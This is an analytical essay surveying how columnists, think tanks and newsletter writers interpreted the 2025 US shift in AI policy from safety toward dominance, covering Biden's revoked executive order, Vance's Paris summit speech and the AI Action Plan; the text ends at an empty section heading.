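# How Opinion Columnists Read the 2025 US Turn from AI Safety to AI Dominance

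## The policy change of 2025 and the opinion writers who responded

In 2025 the US government changed the stated purpose of its policy on artificial intelligence (AI). President Joe Biden had presented AI as a technology of great promise whose dangers the government had to understand and limit. Donald Trump, who returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025, presented it as a contest the United States had to win, above all against China. Within about six months his administration revoked Biden's main order on AI, told an international summit in Paris that it had not come to discuss AI safety, and published a plan for winning an AI race.

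Columnists, editorial boards, guest essayists and newsletter authors disagreed about what these acts meant. Some welcomed the end of a policy they thought fearful, while others thought ending it was dangerous. Others had never liked talk of AI safety and found different faults in what replaced it. Still others kept arguing for tests and safeguards, but now because these would make the country stronger. Much of the disagreement was about whether policymakers in Washington had abandoned the concern with AI safety or were only describing it in different terms.

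### Biden's order and its revocation

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has eight guiding principles. The first begins "Artificial Intelligence must be safe and secure", and the rest concern competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad.

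The order's rules on "dual-use foundation models" mattered most to the large AI companies. These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such a risk: a model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it might automate powerful cyberattacks, or it might evade human control through deception. Companies developing these models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the models' weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the rules covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were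 mainly biological sequences. Biden based the rules on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. The rules required companies to report this information but not to wait for permission before releasing a model.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. By his own count in the Federal Register's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day. The cancelling order, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), opens by justifying the cancellations with general complaints about "unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices", diversity programs and border policy. He did not cancel everything Biden had done on AI. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, noted the next day in *Trump Rescinds Biden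 AI Executive Order* (2025) that a January 2025 order on energy for data centers survived.

Trump gave reasons specific to AI three days later, in Executive Order 14179. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. AI systems were also to be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that hindered the new policy, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it.

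How much changed in practice that week is debatable. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, the repeal "had little substantive impact" because agencies had essentially finished the tasks Biden set them. That seems right for the guidelines and studies, which had deadlines, but less so for the reporting duty, which Biden had made ongoing.

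### The Paris summit

Political leaders and technology executives met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 for the AI Action Summit, the third in a series. The first summit was held in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 nations, including the United States, warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic harm", as quoted in the New York Times report *Vance in First Foreign Speech Tells Europe That U.S. Will Dominate A.I* (2025). At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments.

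The mood had shifted before the AI Action Summit in Paris. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, reportedly at a fraction of the cost. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich attributed the summit's change of tone to DeepSeek's release, France's ambitions for its own AI industry, and the movement for openly available models. On his account, Washington was not solely responsible for the turn away from safety.

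Vice President JD Vance spoke on the second day (full transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He opened by saying that his subject was "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which had given the Bletchley meeting its title. He then made four points: American AI would remain the world's standard, and other countries were welcome as partners; excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off; American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship; and the administration would ensure that AI created jobs.

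The most widely quoted sentence came about halfway through Vance's speech, when he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. What would win it, he went on, was building, from power plants to chip factories.

Vance also told the audience that the people who ask most aggressively for regulation are very often those who already have an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he argued, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Economists call it regulatory capture when established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Reich replied that DeepSeek's success had demolished the notion that safety advocacy is merely corporate protectionism. The Chinese newcomer's success does show that the incumbents' lead was less secure than people had supposed, but it doesn't show why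 those incumbents asked for rules, and a company with an insecure lead may have more reason to want protection.

Near the end of the speech, Vance added a qualification that some accounts leave out. He said he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", "but focus matters". He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to block authoritarian governments from using stolen AI for military intelligence and surveillance. His examples of bad regulation were the European Union's rules on online content and on personal data. Neither set of rules addresses catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or damage on a comparable scale. Vance attacked "safety" as a general habit of caution and said very little about the particular dangers that concerned the Bletchley signatories.

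The United States then declined to sign the summit's closing statement, which more than 60 nations, including China, had signed. The refusal is poor evidence that Washington had given up on safety, though columnists often took it as proof. *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025), an Associated Press report, quotes the statement at some length. Its signatories pledged to narrow digital divides, make AI sustainable, and protect gender equality and linguistic diversity, and "safe" was one word in a string of adjectives. Britain also refused to sign, but a spokesman for the prime minister objected that the statement included too little about national security.

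### The Action Plan

The plan Trump had ordered in January appeared on 23 July 2025 as "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". Its authors were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser. It contains more than 90 federal actions, according to Good Morning America's *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (2025).

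The plan's thirty headings are grouped under three "pillars". *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, summarizes them heading by heading. The longest pillar is about speeding up innovation. Agencies were to find and repeal regulations that hinder AI, encourage models that anyone can download and modify, and use more AI themselves. The infrastructure pillar covers faster permits for data centers, a larger electricity grid and domestic chip manufacturing. The diplomacy and security pillar combines exports of American AI to allies with tighter controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment that rivals can buy. Some headings also cover research into making AI controllable, testing of frontier models (those among the most capable of their time) and biosecurity.

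Trump signed three executive orders the same evening. According to Nextgov's *Trump signs 3 executive orders to advance AI* (2025), one sped up federal permits for AI infrastructure, another directed the Commerce and State Departments to promote American AI abroad, and the third was meant to rid the government of "woke" AI. Most of the plan, though, consisted of proposals, and it covered only what federal agencies could do without Congress. Opinion pages were more divided than the early reaction as a whole, which CSET's analysts found largely positive. They thought the plan might have been well received because it included so many suggestions from the more than 10,000 responses to a public consultation.

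Support for deregulation in Congress had meanwhile proved limited. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration still pursued the aim. Its plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, which Vivek Chilukuri, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), read as a way to get a similar effect, in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In December 2025 Trump signed another order, this one directed at state AI laws. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by describing Biden's order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry", which is a strong description given that the main requirement Biden's order placed on AI developers was to provide information.

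### The safety framing and the dominance framing

Writers on all sides treated 2025 as a change in how AI policy was framed, that is, in what it was chiefly for. The *safety framing* presents AI policy chiefly as a way to prevent serious harm from powerful systems, up to human extinction. The first principle of Biden's order is a mild example: "Artificial Intelligence must be safe and secure." The *dominance framing* presents AI policy chiefly as a contest that the United States must win, above all against China. The White House's web page for *America's AI Action Plan* opens with a pure example: "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence."

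Both definitions include the word "chiefly" because hardly anyone in government used only one framing. Biden wrote in his order that rapid progress in AI "compels the United States to lead", and gave security and the economy among the reasons. Vance kept his caveat about safety. The change was in which aim came first and which one people had to justify in terms of the other. People who wanted safeguards could argue in 2023 that these would prevent a disaster, but in 2025 it became more useful in Washington to argue that they would help the country win. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement that Adamson and Madhani quoted. His list of topics for the next summit put the need for democracies to keep the lead first and the risks of AI second.

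Two columnists can disagree about whether AI safety is over while meaning different things by "safety." Biden's order addresses it alongside fraud, discrimination and privacy. At the Bletchley summit it meant preventing catastrophe, and Vance partly associated it with censorship.

Chilukuri saw a tension between publicly calling for "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology, since foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies. In his view, the framing is itself part of the policy, and other governments' reactions to it can undermine the rest.

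### Who writes opinion, and for whom

News reporters also covered these events, but the arguments about their meaning appeared mostly in opinion writing, which takes several forms. A staff columnist writes regularly under a byline and expresses only his or her own views; many newspapers employ columnists who contradict each other. An editorial usually has no byline and gives the publication's position, as decided by its editorial board. A guest essay, or op-ed, comes from an outsider such as a scholar, a former official or an executive, whom editors often choose because of that position. Newsletter authors publish directly to their subscribers, mostly without an editor and often at great length. Think-tank commentary comes from the staff of research institutes, which have donors and usually a known outlook.

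Only an editorial gives a newspaper's own view. A guest essay by someone who runs an AI company may contain a good argument, but its author has a stake in the outcome, so Vance's question about incumbents applies whichever side the essay takes. Think tanks are harder to place. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the Paris speech as a rejection of "fear-based" policy, roughly as one would expect from an institute that favors free markets. Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* is a collection of short signed comments. Its sentence about a "troubling shift away from safe, accountable AI" is the view of one contributor, Raj Korpan, rather than of Brookings. His main complaint was about cuts to the National Science Foundation.

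The label "opinion" does not reliably show whether a piece takes a side. Wesley Hodges (2025) used *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, an opinion piece in the conservative Daily Signal, to argue against what he called an "overemphasis on AI safety". Paulo Carvao (2025) introduced *What Trump's AI Action Plan Means for US Tech Leadership*, which has the same label, as a breakdown of the plan's contents and history.

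The commentary an outsider can collect is also an uneven sample. Most of it is in English and comes from American or British outlets, so it includes little Chinese or continental European opinion, although Vance addressed much of his speech to Europeans. Subscription walls also hide a good deal. Even The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, a transcript of a public speech, breaks off after a few paragraphs for readers who have not registered. The speech is easy to find elsewhere, but non-subscribers can often read only the sentences of a column that somebody else quoted, which tend to be the sharpest ones. Syndication can make a view look more common than it is, because one column can run in dozens of local papers under different headlines. Such a collection is good evidence of which arguments writers made in 2025 and how they made them, but poor evidence of how many writers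 held each view, and even poorer evidence of what their readers thought.

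## Columnists who welcomed the change

Most of the writers who welcomed the change worked for conservative magazines or free-market think tanks. They thought Biden's safety framing had been a mistake, though they disagreed about why. Several still worried about the dangers Biden had cited.

### The revocation as a safety measure

Sean Thomas made the boldest claim, calling the revocation of Biden's order "a policy switch that might save us all" in his January column for The Spectator, a conservative British magazine. He meant the question in the headline, *Has Donald Trump saved the world?* (2025), fairly seriously.

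Thomas admitted that this sounded backwards, since Biden's requests looked benign. But like many Republicans, he feared that safety standards would become a way to impose progressive politics on AI. He quoted Senator Ted Cruz, who complained in 2024 that companies would have to report how well their models met "NIST's woke AI 'safety' standards" (NIST is the federal standards agency).

Thomas thought the race with China was more important. Both countries were trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, and then superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Whoever succeeded first would "possibly, probably, rule the world". He thought America's lead was small and that Biden's order might have lost it. AI companies were talking of moving to the Gulf states, which offered them land and energy for data centers. Now the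 order was gone and Trump had announced $500 billion of investment, which Thomas likened to the Manhattan Project. On this reasoning, the worst outcome is the Chinese government controlling a superintelligence, so anything that helps American companies build one first makes everyone else safer.

Thomas accepted more of the case for worrying about AI than his tone suggests. He assumed that AI might soon be powerful enough to decide who rules the world, and he borrowed the phrase "God-like powers" from a warning he attributed to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. His argument is weak where it links Biden's order to a lost lead. By his own account, land and energy drew companies to the Gulf, and the order's reporting rules affected neither. He also said nothing about whether the winner of the race could control what it had built, though an American victory would be much less comforting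 if it couldn't.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, had published a calmer welcome two days earlier. *Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025) describes Biden's order as a "top-down, one-size-fits-all measure" that threatened to stifle innovation and invite regulatory capture. This description is odd for the order's narrow reporting duty but fits its many instructions to agencies better.

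The AEI piece's main evidence that things had already improved is Stargate, the $500 billion data center project that OpenAI and its partners announced the day after the inauguration. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told Trump that he had launched it because Trump won the election, though an executive who wants a new president's goodwill has an obvious reason to say so. The piece ends with a forecast from Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would be better than people at almost everything by about 2027 or soon after. It notes that many experts doubt this and that Trump seemed to side with those who believe it, but it doesn't discuss what the government should do if Amodei is right.

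### Europe as the warning

Vance's speech in Paris delighted the same camp. Oliver Wiseman (2025), in *Politician Gives Good Speech*, an item for The Free Press's morning newsletter, called it "a very good speech by a pretty senior politician" and a "blistering warning" about overregulation. Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, compared it with John F. Kennedy's 1962 speech about going to the moon in *The Reverberations of J.D. Vance's Landmark AI Speech*, and thought Vance's might prove far more important.

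Europe was the supporters' favorite example of what to avoid. Matthew Lynn wrote in another Spectator column, *Vance is right, Europe is smothering AI*, that the European Union (EU) had "killed its AI industry stone dead". He blamed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, for imposing strict rules too early and raising costs until most entrepreneurs went elsewhere. He gave no figures, and his one concrete example was that companies such as Apple were switching off AI functions in Europe.

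The dates weaken Lynn's argument. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025, nine days before Vance spoke. Companies can react to a law before it binds them, but Europe was behind in AI well before the AI Act. The Apple example is also doubtful, because when Apple held back AI features from European users in 2024, it blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

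Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute gave a longer history, which fits the dates better. In his commentary on Vance's speech, he argued that Europe had squandered the past quarter-century by piling one restriction on another, most recently the AI Act. He prefers "permissionless innovation", under which people may build and sell a new technology without prior approval, to the precautionary principle, under which developers must first show that it is safe. He thought the most crucial part of the speech was Vance's offer of partnership, and he still hoped that Europeans would "race alongside us", since otherwise China and other autocratic states would fill the gap.

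Regulation could have done real damage in Europe over twenty-five years, but other causes could also have mattered, such as scarce venture capital, expensive energy, and a market split among many languages and legal systems. Thierer did not try to separate their effects, so his account makes it plausible that regulation held Europe back but does not show by how much.

Andrew Stuttaford (2025), in *AI (and Other) Wars*, a column for the conservative magazine National Review, argued that Brussels regulates so much because each new EU rule takes over powers that once belonged to national parliaments, which advances the "ever closer union" that the EU is committed to. If he is right, the EU has a motive to regulate regardless of what the technology is like. His theory helps explain the AI Act, but it also makes Europe a less useful warning for Washington, because US federal agencies aren't trying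 to build a union.

The European example also differed from the American policy it was supposed to discredit. Wesley Hodges, who ran the technology policy center at the conservative Heritage Foundation, repeated Vance's complaints about the EU's rules on online content and personal data, but Biden's order placed nothing comparable on AI companies. Europe's experience would be a fair warning if reporting requirements tend to grow into licensing and heavy compliance work, as has happened in other industries. The supporters seem to have assumed that this would happen with AI, but they did not argue for it.

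### Who gains from safety rules

Vance's point about incumbents appealed to writers who distrusted large technology companies as much as they distrusted regulators. Hodges noted that Vance had once called Big Tech "fundamentally parasitic", and he praised Vance's promise of a "level playing field" for large companies and "little tech". He also repeated the complaint that the EU's data protection law had imposed crushing compliance costs on small firms.

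That complaint shows how regulatory capture could work in AI. Suppose a rule requires every developer to hire lawyers, run tests and write reports. A company with billions in revenue will hardly notice the expense, but a start-up with twenty employees may give up. The large company then has a reason to support the rule even if it makes nobody safer, and frightening stories about AI help get it passed. Vance already held a similar view as a senator, when, according to GZERO Media, he claimed that technology companies talked about existential risk to lobby for friendlier regulations.

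The argument continued into 2026. In June, the libertarian magazine Reason ran an article headlined *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's editorial board was more measured in September. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the paper's opinion newsletter, the board said that AI executives' warnings about a threat to humanity might be self-interested and that their calls for a slowdown deserved skepticism. But the board also granted that there was reason for caution, and objected that overreacting has downsides too.

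These writers mostly offered a motive as evidence. The motive is real, but the same companies also had a motive to welcome deregulation, and they did. The day after the Action Plan appeared, the White House published *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of tributes from the technology industry. It quotes Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, as saying that America's unique advantage "is President Trump". OpenAI's chief policy officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the plan would bring growth and opportunity for everyone. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2025) titled her column *The White House's AI Plan Is a Gift to Big Tech*. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a critic on the left who also disliked the safety framing, said the plan read like a "wish list for Silicon Valley's big A.I. firms".

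If support from incumbents counts against safety rules, it must also count against the Action Plan. Timothy Noah (2026) drew a better conclusion from the same suspicion in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. Writing in The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, he called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. On this view, the risk of regulatory capture is a reason to keep the companies from writing the rules, but not a reason to go without rules.

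Biden's actual rules also fit the theory poorly. The reporting requirement applied mainly to incumbents and spared nearly all start-ups. Someone worried about capture could still argue that the requirement was only a first step, and that its threshold would have covered more companies as computing became cheaper.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind said they supported a coordinated, industry-wide slowdown, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) in The Wall Street Journal. More than 1,000 AI researchers had signed a statement in favor of one. The leaders may have been trying to preserve their positions, because a slowdown that bound everyone would make it harder for newcomers to catch up, but they would also lose a great deal of business. The theory of capture can explain both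 an executive who asks for rules and one who applauds their removal, so it can't show which policy is better.

### Growth and the Action Plan

By July, supporters had a full program to judge, not only a speech. James Pethokoukis (2025) stated the economic case most clearly in *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, an AEI newsletter for readers he addresses as "pro-growth". He praised the plan for being open about its purpose, which was to compete with other countries rather than to govern AI. He thought comprehensive regulation of such a young technology was hopeless, and dismissed it as "compliance checklists nicked from the social-media wars". He wanted the government to expand research, power supplies and data centers instead, and to deal with harms as they appear, an approach he called "proactionary".

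Michael M. Rosen, in the Washington Examiner's *Two cheers for Trump's AI action plan* (2025), agreed. Rosen, an attorney and a fellow at AEI, wrote that AI could "enhance and extend life" and that it would be foolish to suppress it unnecessarily. He was especially pleased that the plan would steer federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules. His example was California's Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of very large models. Gavin Newsom, the state's Democratic governor, vetoed it, complaining that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a model. "When Gavin Newsom is the last line of defense, federal relief is highly welcome," Rosen wrote.

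Newsom's veto is reasonable evidence that the worry about overregulation went beyond Republicans. But in his veto message he also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. He wanted regulation aimed at the right places, including some the bill had missed.

None of these writers tried to estimate how much safety rules had slowed growth, and they would have had trouble finding much effect from Biden's order. It was in force for less than fifteen months, during which American companies kept releasing more capable models and kept the lead that Thomas was anxious to protect. Supporters of the change can fairly reply that the larger effects would have come later, from rules that agencies hadn't yet written, and that nobody can count the companies that never start. That is a reason to be wary of new rules in general,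 but it doesn't show that this order slowed growth much.

How well the proactionary approach works also depends on the kind of harm. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the company can fix the error and compensate the customer, and society learns something. Pethokoukis knew that the approach works much less well for an accident too large to recover from.

Some free-marketeers doubted that the plan was deregulation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, suggests in the subtitle of *Trump's AI Action Plan* that the plan might be "industrial policy in practice", with the government choosing which industries and projects to support. It proposes a "national pause" on subsidies, central frameworks and federal use of AI. The Spectator's American edition was not uniformly enthusiastic either. *Trump gives the government to the machines*, which The Spectator Australia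 reprinted from that edition, summed up the plan's promise to retrain displaced workers as "learn to code".

### Free speech and "woke" AI

The free-speech argument began with a failure of Google's Gemini model, which in early 2024 drew many Nazis as black when users asked for pictures of them. Thomas took this as proof that the fear of a "politically strangled" AI was justified. Rosen cited the same pictures, but he also cited Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which produced antisemitic posts and the name "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025.

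Both episodes show that a developer's choices can distort a model's output, but not that government safety policy was responsible. Google designed Gemini and withdrew the feature after a public backlash, and neither writer connected the pictures to anything in Biden's order. The Grok episode also makes it hard to blame political distortion on safety work in particular.

The best reply to Vance came from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that agreed with him about nearly everything else. Its commentary, published soon after the Paris speech, praised him for standing up to European regulators but objected to his promise that the administration would "ensure" that American AI was free from ideological bias. It argued that ensuring this would require either rules about what models may say or a campaign of pressure on the companies, and that both would be government control of speech.

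The commentary points out that every model has biases and that some people want them. A church in Lucerne set up an AI Jesus to talk with parishioners, and another service offered a Karl Marx chatbot. The commentary argues that competition between openly different models is a better protection than an official standard of objectivity, and better for business. The online version of DeepSeek's R1 model wouldn't discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre freely, which damaged its reputation abroad. American models could suffer similarly if foreign customers came to see them as propaganda.

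The July policy bore out some of Cato's concern. Axios' *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* (2025) describes a "time bomb" in the plan and the accompanying order on "woke" AI, an attempt to dictate how chatbots handle contentious political issues. The order governs only the models that the federal government buys, but a company that sells to the government may not want to maintain a second version for other customers. Rosen praised both the anti-bias provisions and the plan's commitment to free expression. He acknowledged that balancing the two would be difficult but did not say who should decide what counts as bias.

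### Catastrophic risk among the supporters

Hardly any of the columnists who celebrated the end of the safety framing argued that catastrophic risk was nonsense. Lynn didn't mention the subject. Thierer came closest to dismissing it, by quoting a description of the Bletchley summit as a "doom-obsessed mess" and complaining about groups that wanted to pause AI development, but he gave no reason to think the groups were wrong about the danger. Hodges quoted Vance's caveat about safety, so he at least didn't take the speech as a promise to ignore safety.

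Pethokoukis worried that the Action Plan, which he called "conspicuously silent" on AGI and superintelligence, left the country vulnerable to machines that could outthink their creators and act against their wishes. He put the chance of this at "likely not zero" and wanted people to talk about it. He acknowledged that the plan "nods" at evaluation but didn't think it dealt with the main problem. He pointed to "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper that proposes tighter controls on computing power, oversight of data centers and rigorous tests of whether AI systems follow their designers' intentions. It is hard to see how a government could do all this without the sort of regulation he had rejected a few paragraphs earlier. Perhaps he would distinguish a few strict rules for the most dangerous systems from a rulebook for the whole industry, but he didn't say so.

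Rosen withheld his third cheer partly because the plan included so little about copyright and partly because it neglected what he called the "slim but nontrivial" possibility that AI could go rogue. He rejected the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who called in Time magazine for a shutdown of advanced AI development. Rosen preferred voluntary guidelines from industry groups for most risks, but for the worst case he wanted to make sure that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta built in some form of "kill switch".

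Rosen's kill switch is a surprising proposal in an article that calls Biden's order "overly onerous". Biden had asked companies to report what they were doing, while with a mandatory kill switch the government would be telling them how to build their products. Rosen supported his idea with a February 2024 paper, which he described as a set of steps that developers could take. But the passage he quoted is about regulators, who would be able to check remotely what AI chips were doing and perhaps disable them. He may have wanted companies to adopt all this voluntarily, but a company under competitive pressure has little reason to give a regulator that power unless the law requires it.

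Brad Littlejohn, who worked at the conservative think tank American Compass, gave the change a qualified welcome in *An America First agenda for AI?*, a February column for the Christian magazine WORLD. He liked Vance's attack on rules that coddle adults but added that it wasn't "safetyism" to point out the real dangers of such a powerful technology. He thought too much hesitation over nuclear energy could have been disastrous in the 1940s and 1950s, when an authoritarian rival was close behind, and that the same might be true of AI. But he noted that the government had also kept tight control of nuclear technology, including private nuclear power, while AI companies were rushing their products into every part of the economy for profit. He argued that a true America First policy would put the national interest ahead of the market, and he wondered whether an administration with technology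 executives "lining up outside the Oval Office" was ready to do that.

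## Columnists who saw the end of AI safety and thought it dangerous

The Paris summit alarmed another group of writers, who read it as the moment governments stopped treating AI risk as their responsibility. Most were technology journalists, newsletter authors or researchers, and many took seriously the possibility that AGI was only a few years away. They took their timelines largely from the industry. Besides Amodei's forecast, they could cite Sam Altman, who had reportedly told Trump that AGI would arrive during his presidency, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said it could arrive within five years.

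The rest of their case follows from those dates. The companies building these systems admit that they don't yet know how to make them safe. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and a country that slows down alone may fall behind China, so caution has to come from an agreement among governments. Governments had a chance to work on one in Paris, but according to *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, they did nothing with it.

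Executives who sell AI have an obvious reason to exaggerate how powerful it will soon be. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, addressed this in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank. He wrote that nobody has to treat the forecasts as a proven roadmap, but that it would be reckless to dismiss them. This is a good argument for precautions that demand little of companies, such as testing and reporting, but a weaker one for measures that would slow them down much.

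These writers made three claims that are easy to confuse: politicians had stopped talking about safety, countries had stopped cooperating on it, and the US government had stopped overseeing American AI companies. Any one of these could be true without the others.

### The mood before Vance spoke

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for The New York Times, published his column from Paris before Vance's speech. He reported that people there speculated most that week about what the Trump administration would do. Some hoped that Elon Musk, who had often voiced fears about AI, would persuade Trump to be careful. Others expected the investor Marc Andreessen to persuade Trump to leave the industry alone.

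The summit's focus had already shifted away from safety by then. Roose wrote that the "doomers", a mocking name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, had given way to people with a more optimistic vision. Panelists discussed medicine and climate science, while most of the talks about AI taking over were at unofficial side events. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's envoy to the summit, criticized "exaggerated fears" in her opening remarks.

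Roose saw two causes. Macron wanted to show off France's AI industry, for which he had just announced about $112 billion of private investment. The industry also seemed to be realizing that policymakers are easier to excite about AI when they aren't worried that it will kill them. This second point was Roose's impression, and he named no executive who had admitted it, but it fits what executives said on stage. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, telling the audience, "The biggest risk could be missing out." If Roose was right, Vance had the companies' incentives backwards, because they had more to gain when politicians weren't afraid of AI.

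Roose's biggest surprise was how little urgency he found among officials. They talked about "multi-stakeholder engagement", but few were asking what they would do if AI agents replaced millions of office workers, or if AI systems began to improve themselves. He compared them to people on horseback trying to fit seatbelts to a passing Lamborghini. This complaint is different from the one about the program, because an official can worry a great deal about AI and still plan for systems that are several years old.

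Other people who followed the summit gave similar accounts. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the organizers put discussion of the International AI Safety Report in a back room. After Bletchley, more than 30 countries, including France, had backed this 298-page review of the evidence by about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Ó hÉigeartaigh also said that groups wanting to present security threats or company safety plans had to arrange their own sessions in hotels around the city. He thought talk of risk was "not so much deprioritised as excised".

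The writers disagreed about who was responsible. Damian Collins, a former British technology minister, wrote in The New World that the US delegation brought the real change of mood. *Safety Third Is the New Motto at Paris AI Action Summit*, in the venture capital newsletter Newcomer, described Europe's conduct as a "capitulation" to Silicon Valley. Transformer mostly blamed Macron for turning a safety summit into a showcase for French companies, above all Mistral, whose co-founders include his former digital minister Cédric O. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, blamed both the US and French governments in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. He thought Mistral, which wanted fewer rules, had captured French policy.

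Roose's column settles part of this dispute. He described the change before Vance spoke, so the speech can't have caused it, and France had renamed the event and widened its agenda well in advance. But Trump had been president for three weeks when the summit opened and had already revoked Biden's order, so the hosts may have been adjusting to him. Ó hÉigeartaigh also cited a press report that American negotiators had insisted on a closing statement with no mention of existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. It seems that France made safety less prominent at the summit and that Washington then helped remove it from the closing statement.

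### The missing word

Some writers counted how often official statements mentioned safety. Pieter Haeck of Politico noted that the summit's statement did so only three times, according to The Week's *The AI arms race*. In August, Jakub Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found that the word did not appear in an AI statement by the Group of Seven, a club of rich democracies. His example extends the pattern beyond France and the week of the summit.

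Word counts are still weak evidence, since a government can mention safety often without committing to anything. Mowshowitz called the Bletchley Declaration the "usual diplomatic drek" but valued it because the signatories had agreed that there were risks and that they would develop policies to deal with them. The better complaint about Paris is that its text dropped content of this kind. Peter Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, pointed out that France had signed a warning at Bletchley about deliberate misuse of AI and about losing control of it, then left both out of its own text. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Transformer, called the omission "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

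For this reason some of the most worried writers were glad that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Wildeford, a forecaster who also writes a newsletter, thought the statement was mostly platitudes. Mowshowitz considered it worse than nothing, though he complained that Washington had rejected it for the wrong reason, its language about diversity. Newcomer, by contrast, thought the refusal proved that Trump would not accept even a token mention of safety. The reported demand to leave out existential risk, if it was made, is stronger evidence of this than the refusal.

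People who don't specialize in AI also thought something had changed. The Irish Times (2025) concluded in an editorial that national interests and the struggle for competitive advantage now "trump concerns over safety and individual rights". The editorial was even-handed, noting that Europe's own AI industry agreed with Vance about regulation and that skeptics might point to China's signature on a text promising ethical and transparent AI.

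Vincent Ginis, a mathematician and AI researcher in Brussels, compared the summit to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians ignore a comet heading for Earth. His column appeared in the Belgian newspaper De Standaard, and his university republished it in English. Mowshowitz also compared the summit to the film. The comparison conveys their frustration well, but it assumes that disaster is certain, which is the point in dispute. The astronomers in the film had calculated the comet's orbit. The closest equivalent in Paris was the International AI Safety Report, which, as Wildeford summarized it, found real evidence of emerging risks but said that future progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. Those findings were a good reason to give the report more prominence at the summit, but they did not show that a disaster was certain or when it would happen.

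### Cooperation between countries

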